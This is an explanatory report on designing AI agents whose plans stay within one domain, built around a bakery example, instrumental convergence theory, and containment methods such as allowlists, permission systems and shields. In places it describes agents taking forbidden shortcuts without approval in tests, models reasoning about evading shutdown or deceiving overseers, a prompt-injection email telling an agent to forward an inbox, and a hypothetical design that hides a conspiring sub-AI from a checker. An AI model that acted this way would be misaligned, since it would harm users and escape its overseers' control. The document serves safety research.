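# Domain-restricted AI agents: keeping an AI system's plans within one part of the world

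## How a local task can lead to a plan that spans the world

A domain-restricted AI agent is an AI system designed to keep its plans within one part of the world or one subject matter, called its domain. The domain might be a warehouse, a chessboard or the weekly schedule of a single shop. AI safety researchers study such systems because, without a restriction, the best plan a capable planner finds for a small, harmless task may involve distant suppliers, markets and people who have nothing to do with the task. A designer can try to prevent this by limiting what the system can do, which outcomes count toward its goal, which model it uses to plan or what it knows. Judging any of these limits requires understanding how the far-reaching plan comes about, which the example of a small bakery can show.

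### Agents, plans and search

An agent is a system that acts to bring something about. Its actions are the things it can do that change what happens next, such as switching on an oven, sending an email or placing an order. Its objective is the measure it uses to rank predicted results. A plan is a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing them, that the agent picks because of its predicted results. A thermostat also changes the world, but it doesn't plan, because it doesn't choose actions by predicting their results. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, models planning on what people ordinarily do, as when someone who wants to be in New York buys a flight, checks when it leaves and gets up early to pack.

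A system needs a model in which to test candidate plans. This planning model may leave out or alter parts of the system's world model, which is everything it has learned about how the world works. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, has a very narrow planning model. As Carlsmith notes, its models cover only the Go board.

Search means producing candidate plans, testing them in the planning model and keeping the one with the best predicted result. In a six-step plan, doubling the possible actions at each step from ten to twenty raises the number of candidates from one million to 64 million. Real systems therefore skip most of them, by working backwards from the result they need or by trying only what looks promising.

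### The bakery

Suppose a bakery gives an AI agent the single job of having 500 loaves ready on Friday morning. The agent can schedule the staff and ovens, send email and pay for things. It comes up with two plans. Plan A uses only the shop's own ovens, staff and stock, and succeeds with probability 0.90. Plan B does the same baking but also reserves flour and freight capacity at distant mills and carriers, so that a replacement delivery is always available. It succeeds with probability 0.98.

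Write $W$ for the state of the mills and freight, $S$ for the shop's flour and ovens, and $U$ for the number of loaves on Friday. The extra part of plan B works through a chain:

$$\text{plan} \rightarrow W \rightarrow S \rightarrow U$$

Plan A acts on $S$ directly and leaves $W$ alone. The extra 0.08 could come from preventing flour shortages. Suppose the shop runs short of flour in 8 weeks out of 100, and a broken oven ruins the batch in 2 others. Plan A fails in all ten weeks. Plan B changes $W$ so that new flour arrives before Friday, and fails only in the two weeks when the oven breaks.

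The agent ranks plans by a single number, $P(U \geq 500 \mid \text{plan})$, so plan B wins. Nobody told the agent whether it could affect the flour market, and the score has no term for the other bakeries that call the same mills on Wednesday and find no flour left. $W$ affects the score only through its effect on $U$, so plan B would still score 0.98 if the harm to other buyers were ten times worse. Plan B would win even with a score of 0.901, because the size of its lead doesn't matter.

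$W$ is an outside variable, meaning a feature of the world beyond the agent's domain. The agent has a control incentive over $W$, meaning a reason to influence it because doing so raises the objective. Holding spare flour has become an instrumental goal, something the agent seeks because it helps with another goal, and the agent needs no separate desire to hoard. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, gives the example of people on aeroplanes, who all bought tickets because they wanted to get somewhere and needed no separate drive to buy them.

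### Why many goals favour resources

The result so far rests on two invented numbers. The claim that capable planners would tend to extend their plans into the wider world, whatever their task, goes back to the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described "drives", tendencies that will appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. His standard example was a robot that only plays chess. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on the paper, argued that even this robot would try to gather space, time, matter and free energy, because more of these helps with almost any goal. He added that it would start with no concern for whom it hurt in the process. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that certain intermediate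 goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Laid out step by step, the argument about resources and influence needs five premises.

1. The system picks whichever plan has the best predicted result under its objective.
2. Its planning model covers the outside world well enough to predict what more resources or influence would do for the task.
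3. For most objectives, some plan that gathers resources or influence beats every plan that does not.
4. The objective puts no price on outside effects high enough to cancel the gain.
5. The system can find such a plan and carry it out.

If all five hold, then for most tasks the chosen plan gathers resources or influence.

The claim about most objectives requires the plan that gathers resources to beat every alternative, including those that gather little, and not just that the resources would help. Arbital gives the example of a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco, which would get the traveller there but is a worse choice than a $400 ticket that would do the same. Bostrom grants that gathering resources sometimes won't be the best plan. An agent with no easy way to acquire them may do better to leave them alone, and so may one whose rivals have already taken them. Plan B might score below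 plan A if booking the mills used up the money for yeast.

A modest target offers less protection than one would expect. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can still become more certain that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification, so it keeps checking and acquires more resources for further checks, as long as it gives up nothing it values by doing so. Five hundred loaves is also a small target, but an agent that makes success "as probable as possible" has no natural stopping point short of certainty. Limiting what the agent values to one small place doesn't help either. Bostrom's agent that cares about a single planet still has reason to collect resources from beyond it, both to work out better uses for the planet and to defend it.

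Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put this last case into a simple mathematical model. They divide the world into regions. At each step the agent allots resources to the regions and acts in each one, and an action may use resources up or produce more. Its total utility is the sum of its utilities for the separate regions. Now take a region to which the agent is indifferent, so that its utility there is the same whatever happens. Let $u$ be the best result it can get elsewhere without drawing on that region, and $v$ a result it can get with resources from the region, where collecting them pays for itself. If $v > u$, every optimal strategy collects resources there. Some concern for the region helps only up to a point. If the best and worst states of the region differ by at most $\Delta$ in the agent's utility, every optimal strategy still draws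 on it whenever

$$v > u + \Delta$$

If we use probability of success as the utility, $u = 0.90$ and $v = 0.98$ in the bakery example. Plan B therefore still ranks first if concern for the mills and their other customers is worth less than 0.08.

Other theorems try to establish the "most objectives" claim by counting. The best known, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), starts with any assignment of rewards to the states an agent can reach and considers every way of shuffling those rewards among the states. At least as many shuffles favour keeping more options open as favour closing them off. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent maximises its own rewards, not the shuffled ones, so the count alone gives little information about its behaviour. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that the thesis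 is partly true but proves a limit on it. Without knowing an agent's final goals, we often cannot rank its options by how much power they give, though prediction improves when near-absolute power is within reach. These are serious problems for forecasting the behaviour of an agent with unknown goals, but they matter less for the bakery, where the goal is known and we only need to compare 0.90 with 0.98.

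### How hard and how widely the system searches

The main objection is that a program can rank a plan only if its search finds it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that this applies to their own theorems, which assume an agent that, unlike any practical program, always finds the best strategy. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems research project, goes further and says that an optimisation algorithm has no use or meaning outside the search space its designers gave it.

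That seems right for a chess engine. More computing power lets it look further ahead, but only through chess positions, so it will never find a plan that involves a tutor or a power station. A bakery scheduler that can only choose oven times and staff shifts will likewise never score plan B, however fast it runs. The objection is much weaker against an agent built on a large language model, which has learned about mills, freight and contracts from its training text and can send any message it can write. It can reach $W$ without working through 64 million combinations, because "book some spare flour" is an obvious response to a possible shortage. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, an essay that reproduces arguments from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that solving real problems is largely a matter of finding strategies nobody anticipated, and that the same kind of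 thinking finds ways around a programmer's constraints. The essay is about smarter-than-human systems, but an agent does not need to be that capable to think of booking flour.

Thorstad's main doubt is that an agent with several goals may pass up a plan that serves one of them best. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. To test a version of this idea, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. It declined to give people tumours for the sake of research. Plan B is a harder test of scruples because it is so mild that many decent purchasing managers would book the extra flour and see nothing wrong with it.

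*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten current models as agents on seven office-style tasks in a computer terminal, each with an official procedure and a useful shortcut. In one task, a cloud-computing budget was about to run out, and the agent could either scale services down and request an extension or move credits from another team without the finance approval that policy required. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those 86. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect. So the models mostly avoided the shortcut when an approved route was open, which fits Thorstad's picture better than that of a system that considers only success. But most versions of the tasks expressly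 forbade the shortcut, so the result may not carry over to plan B, which nobody has forbidden.

More training towards an objective also doesn't necessarily bring more of this behaviour. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 scenarios to 16 versions of one language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different stages of training. Another model judged whether the answers showed reasoning such as evading shutdown or deceiving overseers. The share of answers that did rose from 25% before reinforcement learning to 46% early in it, then fell to 12% by the end. The study tested written answers, not actions. Its two judge models agreed on only about 69% of the answers, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

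### How software gets things done far away

The bakery agent cannot do physical work itself, and the mill may be several hundred kilometres away. To carry out plan B, the agent would have to act through a supply chain, the linked firms, carriers and workers through which a product's inputs reach its user. For a loaf of bread, that includes farmers, millers, hauliers and whoever services the oven. Nearly all of them accept instructions that software can produce, such as an order form, a payment or a message to a person. Each of these is an interface, a permitted crossing of the boundary around the agent's domain, and people and machines on the other side do the physical work.

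In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), published on Omohundro's site Self-Aware Systems, a chess robot benefits from money because it can buy chess books and hire tutors without knowing how to print or teach. Similarly, the bakery agent can have flour loaded onto a lorry without knowing how to mill grain or drive. If it hires a contractor, it only has to describe the result it wants, and the contractor works out the steps. One order also leads to others, as the mill buys grain and the carrier moves a vehicle off another route, and a shortage at one firm can spread to the next.

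A short list of permitted actions can therefore have far-reaching effects. Sending messages and making payments are only two actions, but together they cover much of what a business can do in the world. Reserving capacity can affect others even if the agent never uses it, because a mill that holds flour for one customer cannot promise it to another.

Trade also limits the agent. It can get only what someone will sell at a price the shop can pay, and a mill may turn the order down. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model predicts that an agent will trade only while trading brings in more than taking things by other means, so a system no stronger than its trading partners will usually pay. But plan B requires only that the agent pay, and the clerk at the mill would see nothing unusual about the order.

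## What a domain restriction is and is not

A domain restriction is any design feature meant to keep a system's plans inside its domain. A missing payment button fits that definition, and so does a gap in the training data, so it helps to see where in the planning process each limit acts. One line sums up how the bakery agent chooses:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi(A)} E_M[u \mid \pi]$$

Here $A$ is the set of actions, and $\Pi(A)$ is the set of plans those actions make possible. The objective $u$ is 1 if there are at least 500 loaves on Friday and 0 otherwise. $M$ is the planning model, and $E_M[u \mid \pi]$ is the average score it predicts for plan $\pi$. $M$ draws on the world model, which holds the agent's knowledge. A designer can limit the actions, the objective, the planning model or the world model. Each choice has a different effect on plan B, the plan that reserves flour and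 freight far away.

- A limit on the actions takes away outside email and payments, so the agent can't make the reservations even if plan B still ranks first.
- A limit on the objective gives no credit for loaves gained by changing the mills, or charges more than 0.08 for changing them, so plan B no longer beats plan A.
- A limit on the planning model holds the mills and freight in their usual state whatever the agent does, so plan B scores 0.90, the same as plan A.
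- A limit on the knowledge keeps the agent from learning that mills and carriers take reservations, so plan B never comes up as a candidate.

Choosing a goal about something nearby is not enough to limit the objective, as Bostrom's single-planet agent showed. *Locality of goals*, an essay on how goals differ, measures a goal's locality by the smallest ball around the system that contains everything one has to look at to check whether the goal is met. The ball is tiny for a sensor reading of 23, larger for a room at 23 °C, and as big as the planet for an end to cancer deaths. (One commenter objected that the size depends on events, since someone might move the room to the other side of the continent.) For the goal of 500 loaves, the ball is the size of the shop, but the agent still prefers plan B because the goal counts only the loaves and not how they are produced.

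A domain restriction can limit the model a system uses for planning without limiting what the system knows. For example, a system may know enough about flour mills to answer a customer's questions about them, but still test its baking plans in a model where the mills never change.

### Means, side effects and knowledge

If a plan works by changing the mills, their state is a means. The test is to hold the mills in the planning model as they would have been without the plan and see whether the predicted result gets worse. For plan B, the predicted result falls from 0.98 to 0.90.

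A side effect is a change that the plan causes but doesn't rely on. The other bakeries' flour shortage is a side effect of plan B, since it adds nothing to the plan's score.

The agent can also use knowledge of the outside world without changing anything there. Suppose it reads that hauliers will strike on Thursday, so it sets aside flour already in the shop. It would have chosen differently without the news, but its choice does not affect the strike.

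These distinctions match a proposal from June 2022. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, challenged readers of an online forum to list the principles they would build into a limited AI meant to do one job without destroying the world (Yudkowsky, 2022). (Corrigibility is, roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.) John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, answered with a principle he called locality, under which the system should avoid having an impact, reasoning or optimising outside some local region of space and time. The ban on impact covers what this report calls side effects, the ban on reasoning covers knowledge, and the ban on optimising covers means.

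Wentworth pointed out that these rules conflict in any reasonably complex case. A system that isn't allowed to reason about the outside can't check whether it is having accidental effects there. A bakery agent that has never heard of other bakeries won't notice that its flour order leaves them short. He advised choosing problems where the rules don't conflict, and otherwise having the system stop with an informative error message. He also wanted the local region to exclude the user, the system's own hardware and all other people, and he ruled out trading with them. Under those rules the bakery agent couldn't order flour at all. Wentworth himself thought a system that followed all his principles would probably do nothing directly useful at first.

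Most domain restrictions are less demanding. Limits on actions, the objective or the planning model mainly target the means an agent uses, and limits on knowledge stop it from thinking of certain means. Nearly all of these restrictions can allow side effects, unless the objective penalizes every change outside the domain. Even plan A has a few side effects, since its ovens draw power from a grid that serves the whole town.

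### Limited tasks and limited powers

An earlier way to keep an AI's plans small was to give it small jobs. Yudkowsky developed this idea in 2015 and 2016 in Arbital entries about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least the breadth of ability that people have. *Task-directed AGI* describes an AGI that carries out a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with bounded effort and resources, rather than pursuing long-term goals in the world on its own. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) gives the example of an order to paint all cars pink, which shouldn't lead to a future filled with pink cars.

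It is surprisingly hard to say when a job is small. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. The entry then gives a goal that seems to qualify and doesn't. A magic broom, taken from Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, has to fill a cauldron by 1 pm, and its score is

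$$U = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is at least 90\% full by 1 pm} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The cauldron takes up little space, the deadline is near, and no score can exceed 1. But a broom that maximises its expected score is in the same position as Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips. Its camera or its memory may be faulty, so another bucket always helps slightly, and there is a series of ever more laborious plans $\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3, \ldots$ with

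$$E[U \mid \pi_1] < E[U \mid \pi_2] < E[U \mid \pi_3] < \cdots$$

and the workshop floods.

Arbital's remedy is to accept any plan whose expected score reaches 0.95, so the broom has no reason to prefer ever greater effort. But the entry notes that this still allows a plan that floods the workshop, or one that destroys the world after 1 pm. Similarly, with a threshold of 0.90, the bakery agent could stop at plan A, but plan B would also pass. A bounded task limits what the agent is told to do and how much effort is rewarded, but not where the agent acts, what it knows or whom it affects along the way.

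Arbital's *Limited AGI* says that an AI with only limited jobs may need only limited material and cognitive powers. Its rule of thumb for a dangerous search is "don't run the search", rather than running it and trying to make sure the right answer comes out. For plan B, that would mean never searching the whole economy for ways to secure flour.

The entry names two obstacles. The first is that instrumental reasons to gain power will turn up all over the system, and the designer would have to remove them in each place. The second is that skill in one domain often comes from a general architecture. An AGI doesn't have separate handmade modules for thinking about cars and planes that a designer could set to different levels. "Limited powers" is therefore more of an aim than a design, because someone still has to find out which powers the system can do without and whether they can be separated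 from the rest.

One type of task-directed AGI, Yudkowsky's "behaviorist genie", is restricted by subject matter. It may understand physical things extremely well, but it models human minds only in very limited ways or not at all. In the comments on *Task-directed AGI*, Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, argued with Yudkowsky about whether an AI can be useful while it depends on people for judgements about people. Christiano thought that asking humans about every medium- or long-term decision would quickly become impractical, and he doubted that a system could carry out instructions well without good predictions about whoever gave them. Yudkowsky answered that making a burrito with few side effects is plausibly much easier than predicting what people would think about the long-term impact of AI burrito-making on society.

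Both are partly right about the bakery. The agent can schedule an oven without a theory of human values, but if it knows nothing about the owner, it can't tell that she would object to an order for 40 tonnes of flour.

### Domaining, mutual information and local scope

Yudkowsky's answer to his 2022 challenge came closer to domain restriction as this report uses the term. It is part of a work of fiction, and a forum post reproduces it under the title *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* (dath ilan is the story's invented world). Under "domaining", he writes that the system should work out only what it needs to know for its task. Ideally, it should think about different fields separately and keep most of its searches inside one field. For instance, an AI designing a part for a molecular machine shouldn't reason about its operators at the same time. Yudkowsky's reason is that many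 of the threats come from reasoning across fields.

Domaining limits knowledge and search, but not actions or side effects, which the same list covers under other headings. The words "most" and "ideally" also allow some searches across fields. Nor does limiting an agent to one field of knowledge limit it to one place. The wheat trade spans several continents, so a bakery agent could keep every search within that field and still arrive at plan B.

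Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, told Wilbin in an interview that the only safe design is an AGI that defers entirely to its human operators. He has reservations about domaining because separating a system's parts makes it less capable and may hide dangers that appear only when the parts are combined. His deliberately cartoonish example, which repeats Wentworth's conflict within a single system, has one component that designs cars and another that checks the designs for long-range effects. If a design includes a small AI that will later conspire with the AIs in other cars, neither component raises the alarm, because the first doesn't evaluate consequences and the second has no access to the reasoning behind the design.

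Jan Kulveit, another researcher who took up the challenge, proposed a limit on the objective. His reply to *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* was an unpolished list, written in about 40 minutes. The first item is a penalty for acquiring resources, based for example on the mutual information between the AI and distant parts of the environment. The mutual information of two variables $X$ and $Y$ is how much, on average, learning one of them tells you about the other. In bits, it is

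$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Suppose a coin toss decides whether the bakery agent books space in a distant mill's store.

- If the store is full exactly when the agent books, one look at the store reveals what the agent did, and the mutual information is 1 bit.
- If the store is full half the time whatever the agent does, a look reveals nothing, and the mutual information is 0 bits.

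An agent that loses score for every bit has a reason to leave the mill alone. Kulveit's one line doesn't specify how far away counts as "distant", how large the penalty should be, or which features of the AI and the environment to compare.

The measure also has two weaknesses that a designer would have to fix. It is symmetric, so it doesn't distinguish influence from knowledge. An agent that copies the mill's stock figures into its memory every morning shares a lot of information with the mill without having affected it. The measure also depends on variation. If the agent books the store every week, the store is always full, so observing it provides no new information, and the mutual information is zero even though the agent controls the store completely. To catch that case, a penalty has to compare the store with how it would have been without the agent.

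Harms's own idea, from 2024, is called "local scope". It limits how far an AI goes without asking. Harms explains it through short stories about an AI called Cora and its owner, Prince. In one of them, Cora considers that people all over the world are dying of preventable causes, and that Prince surely cares about many of them. Trying to save everyone would have large unforeseen consequences and would take Cora beyond the range in which Prince can easily correct mistakes, so Cora only mentions the thought to Prince.

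Another of the stories has a plan much like plan B. Cora has to do the laundry, and could earn more than an outside service charges in the time it would save. Prince isn't around to discuss this, so Cora does the laundry in the ordinary way and can suggest the service later. The boundary here is what Prince can understand and correct, which need not depend on distance. Cora remains free to think about the whole world, and to act in it once Prince agrees. Harms presents the stories as an illustration of the behaviour he wants, not as a method for producing it, and says that a real system would need a deeper and better training set.

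### How it differs from confinement, low impact, short horizons and narrow skill

Confinement puts a barrier around the computer on which the AI runs. Suppose the bakery agent has no network connection and can only print a page of advice for the manager. It can still print plan B, with the phone numbers of six mills, and a manager who trusts the advice will make the calls. The system is confined, but its plan still involves mills across the country. The opposite case is an agent with full internet access that only ever considers oven times and staff shifts.

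A much tighter box would keep the phone numbers in, but a system that confined would be of little use to a bakery. *relevant limited ai*, an entry on the open problem of finding a limited AI that is still useful enough to prevent a catastrophe, describes a hypothetical AI that may output only formal mathematical proofs. A simple program checks each proof, reports a 1 or a 0, and discards the proof, so nobody reads what the AI wrote.

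Low impact concerns how much the world changes, wherever the change happens. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the AI the objective

$$U = u - \mu R$$

where $u$ is the score for the task, $R$ measures the AI's impact and $\mu$ sets the weight of the penalty. To define $R$, they imagine that the signal which switches the AI on has a tiny chance of failing. They then compare the world in which the signal arrives, $X$, with the world in which it doesn't, $\neg X$. One of their proposals describes each possible world $w$ by a list $V_w$ of millions or even billions of values, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and sets

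$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

Kulveit's penalty lacks this comparison with a world where the AI is off.

A plan can have low impact and still depend on another continent. Suppose an oven needs a new control board that only a factory in Japan makes, and the agent orders one. The plan fails without the factory, but a single parcel has no noticeable effect on world trade. An agent can also have a large impact while working only inside the shop, for instance by pouring a drum of old solvent down the drain and polluting the town's water.

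Low impact can require knowledge that a domain restriction would take away. An agent can't estimate $R$ without predicting something about Dhaka and Shanghai. Armstrong and Levinstein's method also doesn't depend on confinement in the usual sense. They recommend a sealed box so that people can't see whether the AI is on, because seeing a working AI would change the world.

That creates a difficulty for any AI that has to communicate. A sensible message shows that the AI is on and may have all sorts of effects, so a strict penalty could rule out every useful message. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest leaving the content of the message out of $R$, but acknowledge that the message can then be very dangerous. For the bakery agent, it might be the order to the mills. They also suggest starting with a very high $\mu$ and lowering it until the AI does something useful, but warn that this isn't especially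 safe, because the AI might do nothing at a million settings and be dangerous at the next. In his 2022 list, Yudkowsky also warns about an AI that aims to reduce its impact as far as possible. It might cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient dies, to keep the larger effects of the cure small.

A short horizon limits how far ahead a system looks. Under the heading of myopia, Yudkowsky suggests splitting a job into brief stages and giving each to a separate copy of the AI that doesn't look beyond the end of its stage. Plan B would easily meet such a limit, since it is over by Friday and the reservations take seconds. A system that keeps one museum clock running for fifty years has a very long horizon but never needs to plan beyond the room. *Locality of goals* adds that a short-sighted goal can go on for ever. Someone who wants an ice cream every few hours never finishes, but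 only has to look a few hours ahead.

A domain restriction is also different from narrow skill, which is about what a system does well. A program that can only trade wheat futures has very narrow skill, but every trade it makes acts on a world market. A large language model that can discuss law and medicine has broad skill, but its plans stay within the bakery if it plans only the bakery's shifts and can change nothing else.

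## Limits on the actions a system may take

The most direct way to keep the bakery agent away from distant mills is to remove the actions that reach them, so that it can't carry out plan B even if it still ranks that plan first.

### Allowlists, least privilege and action masking

An allowlist permits only what is on it and forbids everything else. The bakery agent's list might have four entries:

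- change the oven schedule
- change the staff rota
- order up to 500 kg of flour at a time from the usual mill
- send a message to the owner

An allowlist names the actions an agent may take and rules out all others. If booking a lorry isn't on the list, the agent can't do it, even if nobody thought of forbidding it. A blocklist permits whatever it doesn't mention, so the agent can take a harmful action that the designer forgot to list. When the designer forgets an entry on an allowlist, the agent loses a useful action.

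Security engineers usually fill in the list by the principle of least privilege, which is that a program should have only the access its task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies this principle to AI agents at five levels. A designer can limit which tools the agent sees, whether it may use a tool at the current step, which details it may fill in, how much data the tool returns, and how much authority the agent can pass on to a helper. The flour entry limits the details by fixing the mill and capping the amount.

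According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent can typically call every tool it has, whether or not the current task needs it. Agents also don't reliably limit themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 language-model agents chose a tool with more access than necessary over 30% of the time. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes instructing or training agents to prefer the least powerful tool that can do the task, but the agent would still make the choice.

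A permission system uses ordinary code to allow or block each tool call (a request to do something such as send an email) before it takes effect. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system. In its example, a user asks an agent to work through a to-do list in an email. The list says to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. One of those emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger (a prompt injection). At that point the rules let the agent read 20 emails and send Slack messages to the user. No rule permits sending email, so the code blocks the forwarding even if the hidden instruction has fooled the agent.

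Progent's rules can change during a task. A language model writes the first set from the user's request and proposes updates as new information comes in. An update that only removes permissions takes effect at once, but one that adds a permission needs approval.

Action masking comes in earlier, before the agent has chosen. Let $p(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the agent picks action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $m(s,a)$ be 1 if the rules permit that action and 0 if they don't. The masked agent picks with probability

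$$\tilde p(a \mid s) = \frac{m(s,a)\,p(a \mid s)}{\sum_b m(s,b)\,p(b \mid s)}$$

Suppose the bakery agent would book the mill with probability 0.6, change the rota with probability 0.3 and do nothing with probability 0.1. Masking the booking raises the other two probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. A language model writes a tool call in small pieces of text, so the mask has to work on those pieces. The system built in *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) blocks a piece if it can only lead to the name of a forbidden tool.

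### Checking that a safe action will remain

A rule that checks each action separately can allow one that later leads to an outcome the rule was meant to prevent. Suppose a mill offers the bakery a free trial that becomes a year's contract unless the mill agrees to cancel it. Accepting the trial doesn't yet commit the bakery to anything, but from then on the agent can't be sure of avoiding the contract.

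A stronger rule permits an action only if the system can be certain of staying in the permitted states afterwards, whatever the rest of the world does. Let $\mathrm{Next}(s,a)$ be the set of states that could follow when the system takes action $a$ in state $s$. The algorithm has three steps.

1. Start with the set $K_0$ of all permitted states.
2. Remove every state from which no action keeps all the possible next states inside the set:

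$$K_{n+1} = \{\, s \in K_n : \mathrm{Next}(s,a) \subseteq K_n \text{ for some action } a \,\}$$

3. Repeat until nothing changes, and call the remaining set $K$.

In state $s$, the system may then take action $a$ only if $\mathrm{Next}(s,a) \subseteq K$. If the number of states is finite, the algorithm always stops, because every round before the last removes at least one state.

For example, suppose a delivery robot works in the bakery's yard, which has six squares, with 1, 2 and 3 in the top row and 4, 5 and 6 below them. Square 6 is the public street and lies outside the robot's domain. The robot must move at every step. A one-way door leads from square 1 to square 2. Square 2 is greasy, so the robot may skid into square 3 when it tries to move down. Square 3 is steep, so the robot may slide into the street when it tries to move left.

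| Square | Moves, and where each can lead | Moves the rule permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | right: 2; down: 4 | down |
| 2 | right: 3; down: 5 or 3 | none |
| 3 | left: 2 or 6; down: 6 | none |
| 4 | up: 1; right: 5 | up, right |
| 5 | left: 4; up: 2; right: 6 | left |

The algorithm starts with $K_0 = \{1,2,3,4,5\}$. In the first round it removes square 3, because either move from there can end in the street. It keeps square 2, because both moves from there lead to squares still in the set. In the second round it removes square 2, because either move from there can lead to square 3, which is no longer in the set. The third round changes nothing, so $K = \{1,4,5\}$.

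A simpler rule that only forbids driving into the street would let the robot go from square 1 to square 2, and perhaps from there to square 3, where it has no safe move left. The stronger rule stops it at square 1, two moves before anything could go wrong. The bakery agent's free trial is like square 2, because a simpler rule would allow it even though it could lead to a point where no safe move is left.

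### Shields and their successors

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied this idea to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They treat the problem as a game in which the system picks an action and the environment picks the outcome. The set $K$ is the game's winning region, the states from which the system can stay safe whatever outcomes the environment picks. A program called a shield uses $K$ to block unsafe actions.

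One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows in at up to 2 litres a second while the valve is open, and flows out at between 0 and 1 litre a second whether or not it is open. To limit wear, each new valve setting must last at least three seconds. If nobody draws any water, opening the valve for three seconds can add 6 litres, so the shield blocks the system from opening it when the tank holds more than 93.

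The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. Replacing unsafe choices works even with a system that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. But the system may never learn to avoid the unsafe action, so the shield has to stay on after training. In a driving simulation, a car with a shield never crashed and learned faster than one without, which was still crashing at the end of the run.

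The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the environment. If water came into the tank at 3 litres a second, the shield's calculations would be wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the method's main downside. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) write that the theory is well studied but that researchers have rarely applied it, partly because many of them lack the expertise to build a suitable model.

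Certainty is also often impractical to require, so newer shields tend to use probabilities. Pranger and Könighofer's software calculates the risk of an action as the chance of eventually reaching a forbidden state if the system takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits the action if this risk is at most a threshold $\delta$.

In the yard, suppose the robot skids from 2 into 3 one time in ten, and slides from 3 into the street half the time when it tries to go left. Write $r_2$ and $r_3$ for the lowest achievable risk from each square. Then

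$$r_2 = 0.1\,r_3, \qquad r_3 = 0.5 + 0.5\,r_2$$

which gives $r_2 \approx 0.053$ and $r_3 \approx 0.53$. With $\delta = 0.05$ the robot still can't enter square 2, but with $\delta = 0.10$ it can. A threshold for single actions doesn't limit the total, though. A robot that drives from square 1 into square 2 on ten separate trips has about a 42% chance of ending up in the street, even though the shield approved each of those ten moves. (Once the robot has skidded into 3, no move meets the threshold, and the shield can only fall back on the least risky one.)

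Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, limit the risk over a whole task instead. Their method describes an agent's situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has permission to write files. It then calculates

$$V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{k-1}(s')$$

where $D(s)$ contains the permitted actions and $V_k(s)$ is the highest possible probability of reaching a harmful state within $k$ steps. $V$ is 1 in a harmful state and 0 once the agent has stopped and handed over to a person. The maximum assumes that the agent always picks the most dangerous action it may take, so the bound holds for any language model that someone later puts behind the same shield.

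The probabilities come from records of earlier runs, with a margin for error because those records may contain no accidents. When Baheri and Wei built a shield without this margin, it estimated the risk as zero, yet an adversarial agent caused harm every time. The shield they propose treats an action with no record as potentially harmful. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach and also reports that shields built on single best estimates can fail.

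### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden plan

The bakery's allowlist caps each flour order at 500 kg but doesn't limit the number of orders. The agent could place 80 orders and buy 40 tonnes of flour without breaking a rule.

The safe-state algorithm can prevent this if the designer realises that the total matters and makes each state record how much the agent has already ordered. The designer then forbids every state in which the week's total exceeds, say, two tonnes, and the shield blocks the fifth order.

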